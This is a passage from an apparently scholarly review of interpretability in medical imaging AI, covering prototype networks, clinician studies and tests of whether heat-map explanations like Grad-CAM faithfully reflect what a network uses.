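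Rudin's policy proposals depend on the first of these premises. One would forbid the use of an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### How a prototype network reads a mammogram

Rudin acknowledges that interpretability has no clear definition for images. She starts from how experts explain a visual judgement to each other, often by pointing to parts of the picture and saying why they matter. Prototype networks imitate this by comparing patches of a new image with learned example patches, called prototypes, and adding up the similarities.

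Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted this design to breast masses on mammograms. Their network first classifies the edge of the mass, known as its margin. A margin can be circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes), and a spiculated margin suggests cancer. The computation has six steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the cropped image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each with 512 numbers.
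2. The network stores 11 prototypes: four for circumscribed margins, three for indistinct ones and four for spiculated ones. Each is a list of 512 numbers copied from one cell of a training image, so software can display the patch it came from.
3. For every cell and every prototype, the network computes the squared distance $d$ between the two lists and converts it into a similarity $s$, using a small constant $\epsilon$:

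$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$$

4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities among the 196 cells.
5. It multiplies these 11 averages by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each type of margin.
6. It combines the three margin scores into a probability of cancer:

$$y = -16\,c - 10\,i + 6\,s_p, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(y-155)/100}}$$

Here $c$, $i$ and $s_p$ are the scores for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the similarity in step 3 is about 4.6 for identical lists, 0.7 at a distance of 1 and 0.1 at a distance of 10, so only close matches get a high similarity. In the last step, with invented scores of −8, −4 and 10, $y$ is 128 + 40 + 60 = 228 and the probability of cancer is about 67%.

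A radiologist can see which known masses the network matched to the new one and how much each match contributed. Barnett and colleagues think a probability alone would be of little use, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being malignant, so probabilities of 5% and 95% would lead to the same decision.

This readable arithmetic does not stop a network from learning shortcuts. Barnett and colleagues first trained an ordinary prototype network, which was highly accurate but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and the team added a training penalty for prototypes that responded elsewhere. In the final network, 94% of the most strongly matching pixels lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the ordinary prototype network and 45% for Grad-CAM maps of a conventional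 network. These figures measure localisation, which the penalty was designed to improve, so they do not show that the new explanations are more faithful than Grad-CAM.

The last step of Barnett and colleagues' network works like a concept bottleneck model. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as routing predictions through scores for human-defined concepts, such as specific clinical findings. TCAV, by contrast, estimates a concept's influence after training. With a bottleneck, a doctor who disagrees with the score for "spiculated" can change it and recompute the probability of cancer. But someone has to choose the concepts and label them in the training images, and the final prediction cannot use anything the concepts leave out. The part of the network that scores each concept may also be as opaque as any other network.

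### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The evidence for this claim is strongest for tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests. On such data, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained far more accuracy by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

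For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy, and reports that prototype networks have been "approximately as accurate" as the networks they came from. Rudin also argues that a finite data set often allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy. The larger this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include an interpretable model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a given task or that anyone can find it.

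Barnett and colleagues' results are mixed. They measured accuracy by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their network scored 0.951 for the type of margin, against 0.947 for a conventional network. For malignancy it scored 0.84, against 0.87 for a conventional network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. The test set had only 75 images, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.84 runs from 0.74 to 0.94, and the gap between the two networks could easily be due to chance.

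If the gap is real, it may come from information that the readable model cannot use. Barnett and colleagues suggest that the conventional network may have inferred a patient's age from the density of her breast tissue. They call this confounding information but say that age could help predict malignancy. Excluding age might make the model easier to justify but less accurate.

Le and colleagues find several studies in which prototype models matched opaque ones on their benchmarks, though the prototype models were more complex to design and train. Because new models usually differ from older ones in other ways too, such as their training data, Le and colleagues recommend comparing each model with the same network without its prototype layer. The evidence so far suggests that developers can sometimes avoid losing accuracy on images, but it doesn't show that they always can.

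### "This looks like that"

A prototype network explains its output by matching one image patch to another that it scores as similar. This explanation makes sense to a person only if the network's measure of similarity is close to human judgment. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this on photographs of birds. When they added noise that people cannot see, the network still classified the bird correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head.

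That noise was designed to fool the network, but the problem in Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment could arise by accident, for example when images come from different sources. They saved the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. When they showed the network uncompressed photographs of these species, the similarity scores fell sharply, although people could barely see a difference. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, while its explanation pointed to a part of the bird. They do not reject prototype networks, but they urge caution in medical imaging, where such a mistake is harder to notice than a bird's head being matched to a stomach.

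The highlighted patch can also mislead. Software draws it by enlarging the coarse grid of similarities through interpolation, as it does for Grad-CAM, and boxing the top 5% of values. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that each cell of the grid depends on far more of the image than the box contains. In most of the networks they reviewed, every cell could draw on the entire image, and in the network with the lowest average, a cell could draw on about 70% of it. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) likewise finds that the enlarged region tends to cover much more than the relevant pixels.

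*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) introduces a way to measure how much pixels outside the box can affect the match. The test changes only those pixels and searches for the changes that weaken the match most. In one example, the similarity fell by 75%. This shows that outside pixels can matter a great deal, but because the test looks for the most damaging changes, it doesn't show that they usually do.

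Engineers can reduce this problem. Sacha and colleagues train the network to give similar matches when everything outside the highlighted region is hidden. Carmichael and colleagues limit how much of the image each cell can draw on and highlight exactly that area. Their network is about as accurate as other prototype networks. Without such changes, only the middle of a prototype network is readable. The layers that produce the 512 numbers are opaque, and separate software draws the box afterwards, much as it would draw a post-hoc heat map.

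### What happens when clinicians use one

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Thomas Grote defends interpretability by design as the most promising response to opacity in medicine. Grote compares it with post-hoc explanation and with reliabilism, the view that Durán and Jongsma hold.

There is little evidence on how well such models serve Grote's two purposes, working on new data and supporting good decisions. Le and colleagues surveyed prototype learning in medical imaging up to November 2026 and examined 101 studies in detail. Only 26 of these studies present models that explain their predictions with image parts or past cases. Four of the 26 report results on data from a source not used in training, and four others test whether the explanations are faithful. Only two tested the explanations with people, and one of those had just two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. Le and colleagues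 chose many of the 101 studies because their methods were new, so the wider literature may contain more user studies.

In the other study with people, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally do this by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, so none of the participants had trained to do it by eye. The researchers adapted a prototype network to choose among 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. They also simplified it so that the four displayed prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average. Even a model that is interpretable by design may therefore need an abridged explanation.

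Each clinician assessed 65 images in each of three stages, which were at least a day apart. In the first stage, they saw only the image. The second stage added the model's estimate, and the third added the explanation, which consisted of heat maps and matching patches from training images.

| | Image only | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
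| Clinicians' estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates clearly helped (p = 0.008), but the further gain from the explanations was not significant (p = 0.6). The model alone had a mean error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. The explanations slightly but significantly raised the clinicians' confidence, but did not significantly change how much they trusted the model or how closely they followed it. The clinicians also did not get significantly better at following the model when it was more accurate than they were and ignoring it when it was not. After the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their practice.

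Results varied widely between clinicians. With the explanations, six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would. One clinician found the heat maps and boxes "very confusing". Another lost interest in the algorithm because of the explanations and stopped looking at its estimates. That clinician's error rose by 4.4 days. A third agreed with the validators and wrote that proven accuracy was "as much explanation as I need to use it confidently".

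Ten people are too few to rule out a real benefit. The individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues list give a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the small gain and added confidence. The trial counts against assuming that clinicians will use a model better because its explanation is part of its computation. It does not refute Rudin's claim that readable models are easier to troubleshoot, since it did not ask clinicians to find faults in the model.

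### Where the positions part

Defenders of post-hoc explanation, validators and supporters of interpretable design disagree on four questions that experiments can address:

- **Does an explanation show what the model used?** Rudin expects separate explanations to fall short here. Hatherley and colleagues need them to be accurate enough for users to predict how the model will behave.
- **Does a sensible-looking explanation make it more likely that the prediction is right?** If it does, a doctor can use it to decide whether to trust the output for a particular patient. Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that explanations can do this.
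- **Can explanations expose shortcuts that accuracy tests miss?** Even Ghassemi and colleagues allow that they may.
- **Do experts decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone?** If they do not, validators can argue that hospitals should spend the money on more testing, even when the model is interpretable by design.

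## Does a heat map show what the model used?

Nobody has an independent record of what a network relied on, so researchers cannot check a heat map directly. Instead, they alter the image or the network and see whether the map and the output change as they should, or they build artificial problems whose answers they know. Some papers report a map's overlap with experts' markings as if it were faithfulness. For example, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) describes networks trained so that their Grad-CAM maps fall inside radiologists' boxes, and calls the result "spatial faithfulness".

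### Removing and restoring regions

If the network used a region, removing that region should change the score. A deletion test removes regions one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and reruns the network after each removal until no regions are left. If the map is faithful, the score drops early, so the area under the score curve is small. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the regions in the same order. If the map is faithful, the score rises early, so the area is large.

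Take the pneumonia X-ray again, where the network responds to the metal marker. Divide the image into the marker, the haze, the healthy lung and everything else. Map A ranks the regions in that order, while map B puts the haze first and the marker last. Invented scores might run like this:

| Test | Start | After 1 region | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
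| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Each area is the area under the straight lines joining the five points. For the first row, it is ¼ × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.35. Map A does better on both tests, although a radiologist would probably prefer map B.

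Winning one of these tests only means that one map did better than another. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, point out that some other choice of regions might lower the score faster than the best map's regions do. The tests can also miss duplicated evidence. If there is haze in both lungs and either patch is enough for a high score, removing the first patch will hardly lower the score, even though the network used it.

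Sundararajan and colleagues warned of a more serious problem. The removed part of the image has to be replaced with something, and the unfamiliar replacement may itself lower the score.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that the choice of filling can decide the result. They tested seven explanation methods on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses "attention" weights to control how much each patch draws on the others. The network classified breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On 116 test scans, they removed patches in steps of 5% and filled the holes with black, with white, or with the darkest value in the scan. In a fourth version, attention masking, they left the pixels unchanged and stopped the transformer from drawing on those patches.

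These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with the gradients of the class score, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients. When removed patches were filled with black, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The value used for black lay outside the range of every test scan, so the network's confidence probably collapsed regardless of which patches were removed first. A hospital that ran only this test might discard all seven methods, while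 one that used attention masking would find Grad-CAM much better than chance. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option because it removes a patch completely without inventing pixel values. It also separates the methods more clearly, but that doesn't prove it ranks them correctly.

A second pitfall that Poolpol and colleagues describe is that two of the seven methods show only attention weights, so they produce the same map whichever class the user asks about. For a fair comparison, they also averaged the other methods' maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random order, so much of Grad-CAM's lead came from its maps being specific to a class.

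A map's appearance was a poor guide to its score. Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, but their scores differed substantially. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout scored about the same, even though their maps of a scan without a lesion looked quite different.

This comparison covered one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a map can be faithful to a network that is often wrong, but the ranking might not hold for a better network. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored close to zero on brain tumour MRI in a test of how well a map picks out the information needed for a correct classification. The best method in that test, ScoreCAM, scored only 0.084. The two results don't contradict each other, because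 the scans, the network and the test were all different, but they suggest that any claim about Grad-CAM's faithfulness should name the network and the test.

Researchers can also deal with unfamiliar images by removing the top-ranked regions from the training images too and retraining the network. Poolpol and colleagues cite such a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, in which several methods did about as well as a random ranking. However, the retrained network may pick up other evidence, so the result is less informative about the network that a hospital uses.

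### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. If a map does, it should change when that learning is destroyed, even though the image stays the same. In the first test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised the false labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

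Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative slopes at each layer, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the attributions changed almost at once, but the bird in the photograph remained recognisable in the map, so a viewer could easily have missed that the network was now useless.

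Many researchers went on to use this test to choose between methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that it cannot bear that weight, for two reasons. One is that noise scores well. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

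where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that coloured pixels at random and ignored the network would pass easily. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps to explain their good scores.

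The other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the grass in a photograph, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the grass. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential when they pass through random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled single layers of such a network, its class scores remained significantly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, but the test marks it down for this. In deletion tests with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, although the randomisation test suggests the opposite order.

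The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps changed visibly when the network's weights were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that the results also vary with how the random weights are drawn.

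Binder and colleagues still accept the basic idea that a change in the weights should affect the explanation. They recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check and not to rank methods that pass. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it instead. Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest gap between methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Their efficient version scrambles the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

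$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the scrambled network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the attribution values, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over their range. A positive $q$ means the map has lost structure, as it should.

These repairs may not help with Grad-CAM, the most common clinical heat map. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (November 2026) applied the original test and both repaired versions to Grad-CAM on three types of network. It reports that all the values were zero or very small, regardless of the network's accuracy, and concludes that these measures are not suited to evaluating Grad-CAM. The test is still standard, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the measures of fidelity.

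*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, describes a simpler check of the same kind that needs no scrambling. The user generates a map for a class that the network did not predict. If it looks the same as the map for the predicted class, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute, the maps cannot explain why the network chose one class over the other.

### Small changes to an X-ray

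A faithful map should change when a small alteration to the image changes the prediction, and stay the same when the alteration leaves the prediction unchanged. In the Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute study *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), Zhang, Chao and colleagues call the first property sensitivity and the second robustness. They measured both by correlating changes in the prediction with changes in the map, using 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images.

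None of the seven methods did well. On the chest X-rays, the best correlation was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). Zhang and colleagues also tested a company's research prototype without access to its internal workings. They altered X-rays so that the prototype's AUROC fell by 8.6% while its heat maps stayed the same. Two radiologists who tried to pick out the altered images from 270 pairs were right less than 44.8% of the time.

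The researchers chose these alterations so that the map and the prediction wouldn't change together, much as Hoffmann and colleagues chose the noise that made a bird's head match a stomach. A hospital therefore can't use the low correlations to estimate how often the map and the prediction diverge on ordinary X-rays. The prototype result is still worrying for anyone who hopes a heat map will look odd when the model is failing.

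### An impossibility theorem

Testing can cover only some networks and some images. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output for the image minus the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods.

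A model with a single feature illustrates the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. Completeness then fixes the attribution at the output at 1 minus the output at 0, whatever happens in between:

| Output at 0, ½ and 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, ½, 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | No change |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | Output falls |
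| 0, −1, 0 | 0 | Output rises |

Each output follows straight lines between these points and continues in the same direction after 1. The second row is Sundararajan and colleagues' example against plain gradients. Integrated gradients does give the feature credit, but that credit does not mean that changing the feature now would change the output.

The theorem extends this to many features under two conditions:

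- The user asks about a range of values around the feature's actual value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. A black baseline usually does.
- The type of model is flexible enough to follow any chosen pattern inside the range and a simple two-piece linear function outside it. Ordinary neural networks are.

Suppose a user has to decide from a pixel's attribution alone whether the network responds to changes in that pixel. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering correctly when it does respond, and specificity the chance when it does not, each for the least favourable network. Then

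$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing. This is because, for any attribution and any behaviour near the image, some network has that attribution and behaves that way.

Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, want them to help people predict how the output would change if the image changed. The theorem shows that two popular methods cannot guarantee this, but not that they always fail. Networks trained on real data are not the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues allow that knowledge of the data or the training might make attributions more informative.

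Their experimental results were not encouraging, however. They trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a pixel's value would raise the output, and if the pixel mattered at all. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME all performed close to guessing, although plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data. The experiments tested only single pixels, so they are little evidence of whether a map can identify an important region the size of a lesion.

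The theorem does not rule out every approach. The plain gradient answers the question correctly for very small changes, and most methods do so for linear models. Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it discards negative values, so its attributions need not add up to anything in particular, but that is no evidence in its favour. Anyone who can run the network many times can also measure its behaviour directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the network's output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether it responds to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a response. An engineer can run this test for a suspected marker. It is a more laborious version of Babic and colleagues' proposal to let doctors vary the input.

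### When a good model needs an irrelevant region

Even a faithful map can mislead an expert about the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss variables that contain no information about the label but still improve the prediction, known as suppressors. Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use an example with two features:

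$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

Think of $x_1$ as the brightness of a patch of lung and $x_2$ as the brightness of an empty corner of the X-ray. The signal is +1 if the patient has the disease and −1 if not. The noise is the exposure, which brightens or darkens the whole image and has nothing to do with the disease. The best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the exposure and leaves the signal:

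| Patient | Exposure | Lung patch $x_1$ | Corner $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Healthy | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Diseased | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Healthy | −3 | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The corner is equally bright in diseased and healthy patients, so its brightness alone can't distinguish them. But its weight is −1, equal in size to the lung patch's. For the first patient, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 4 to the lung and −3 to the corner. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that assign importance to suppressors such as the corner.

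A deletion test would not count this as an error. Setting the corner to 0 in the second patient's image changes the output from −1 to 2, so the model wrongly reports disease. The map is right in the sense that the model needs the corner. But a real change in exposure would change both the lung and the corner, and the output would stay the same. Haufe and colleagues therefore question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning.

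A radiologist who sees the corner lit up might wrongly conclude that the network has learned a shortcut and reject a sound model, or wrongly conclude that the corner contains an unknown sign of the disease. The metal marker would look the same on the map, because the map does not distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. The training data can help show whether the corner's brightness alone predicts the diagnosis, perhaps because sicker patients have their X-rays taken at the bedside with different settings. If it does, the network may be using it as a shortcut. If it doesn't, the corner may be a suppressor, although some regions are informative only in combination with others. A highlight in an unexpected place is therefore a reason to investigate before deciding whether to reject the model. Even a harmless suppressor is worth recording, since this model would fail at a hospital whose software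 blacks out the corners.

Rudin's readable models have the same problem. The weights 1 and −1 are visible, but a reader who doesn't know how the data arose will still misread the second one. Haufe and colleagues favour methods that relate each feature separately to the model's output. In the example, the output equals the signal, which is unrelated to the exposure, so such a method gives the corner an attribution of zero. That is the better answer for someone who wants to learn about the disease, but someone who wants to know when the model will fail needs to know that it depends on the corner, and the zero doesn't show this.

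### Problems with known answers

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing explanation methods on problems they design themselves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes the "white box check", which applies an explanation method to a simple model whose reasoning researchers already know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods did poorly on artificial data containing suppressor variables.

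In a careful test of this kind, the climate scientists Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells. Each cell contributed to a regional climate variable through its own piecewise linear function, and the variable was the sum of these contributions, so the correct attribution for every cell was known. A network trained to predict the variable explained just over 99% of its variation.

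On 100,000 test maps, the attributions from integrated gradients, occlusion and two related methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the correct ones. The plain gradient's correlation was almost zero. Mamalakis and colleagues explain that the gradient measures how much the output would change if a cell warmed slightly, rather than how much the cell's present temperature contributes to the output.

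A sum of separate contributions is close to a best case for integrated gradients and occlusion, because both would recover the contributions exactly if the network had learned the function exactly. The scores may therefore fall below 1 because the network differs slightly from the function. Such differences can lower a map's score even when the map is faithful to the network.

The next test used pictures and a convolutional network, the type that most medical heat maps explain. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames covered more of an image, and its accuracy was above 99%. When squares cover more, an accurate heat map should show their pixels as evidence for the decision and the circles' pixels as evidence against it. In the examples discussed in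 the paper, integrated gradients scored only 0.5 to 0.6 this time. The best method, at 0.8 to 0.9, was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Another version scored only 0.1 to 0.2 because it marked both circles and squares as evidence for the decision.

They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Several methods, including integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, now highlighted only the outlines of the frames, because the frames' own pixels had become 0 and so received no credit. A change of units, such as from kelvin to Celsius, could have the same effect on a real map.

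### When methods disagree

Real images have no known correct heat map to check against, and different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they came across such disagreements in their daily work. They had no principled way to resolve them. Methods also disagreed on medical images in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, which compared maps from 20 networks that diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Methods that work with gradients in similar ways agreed most closely, while Grad-CAM and occlusion correlated poorly with the rest and with each other.

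The plain gradient and integrated gradients can produce different maps that are both correct, because they measure different things. Agreement between maps is only weak evidence that they are correct. The four methods that reached 0.8 on the climate data are closely related mathematically and would tend to make the same mistakes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree. This spares users confusion, but it removes a warning sign without showing that the shared explanation is correct.

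## Does a sensible-looking heat map mean the prediction is right?

Faithfulness tests require access to the network and often thousands of runs. A radiologist reading one X-ray has only the finished map, and would naturally check whether it highlights the right part of the body. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that heat maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant spots.

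A sensible-looking heat map is evidence that a prediction is right only if such maps are more common with right predictions than with wrong ones. Suppose a network flags pneumonia on 100 X-rays and is right about 40 of them. If 90% of the maps look sensible in both groups, 36 right flags and 54 wrong ones have sensible maps. A flag with a sensible map then has a 36 in 90 chance of being right, which is 40%, the same as before anyone looked at the map. If only 30% of the wrong flags had sensible maps, that would be 18 wrong flags, and the chance would rise to 36 in 54, or 67%.

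### Measuring where a map points

The hit rate is the share of findings for which the hottest point of the map falls inside the area experts marked. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area that both the map and the marking cover, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If experts mark 6 cells of a grid and the map highlights 10, including 4 of those 6, the overlap is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33.

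Both measures compare the map with a real finding, so they don't apply to false alarms. To learn whether maps separate right flags from wrong ones, researchers can give each flag's map a score and calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right flags score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right flag scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a lower value means that wrong flags tend to score higher.

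### Two early studies of chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on networks that detect pneumonia or pneumothorax (air that has leaked around a lung). They judged each method by whether its maps located the finding, changed when they scrambled the network's weights, and stayed similar when they retrained the same type of network or trained a different type.

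Every method failed at least one of these four criteria. For location, the researchers compared the maps with an "average mask", the average of the experts' markings on other patients' X-rays. This mask is the same for every patient and doesn't involve a network. Seven of the eight methods failed to beat it on either task. The exception was XRAI, which builds a map from regions with high integrated gradients, but its maps changed too little when the researchers scrambled the network.

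The scores below show how well the maps ranked the pixels of the finding above other pixels, with 1 as a perfect score:

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average mask | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| XRAI, the best explanation method | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| A network trained to locate the finding | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The average mask does well because pneumonia always appears in the lungs, and the lungs are in roughly the same place on every X-ray. A map can therefore highlight a reasonable area without containing any information about the patient or the network. Arun and colleagues recommend locating findings with a network trained for that task.

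Their two criteria about retraining are more debatable. Two networks can be equally accurate but rely on different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not agree across networks. They also point out that useful evidence can lie outside the experts' markings. For example, a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, but much of the tube may lie outside the marked area.

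*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Adriel Saporta and colleagues, compared seven explanation methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding as a reference, and three others marked the same findings independently. The researchers scored the methods and the second group of radiologists against the reference. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

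Accurate predictions did not guarantee well-placed maps. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, the network had an AUROC of about 0.97, but the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only about 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues also found that maps tended to be better placed when the network was more confident. But a doctor can look at the network's confidence directly, so the map is useful as a check only if it adds information beyond that.

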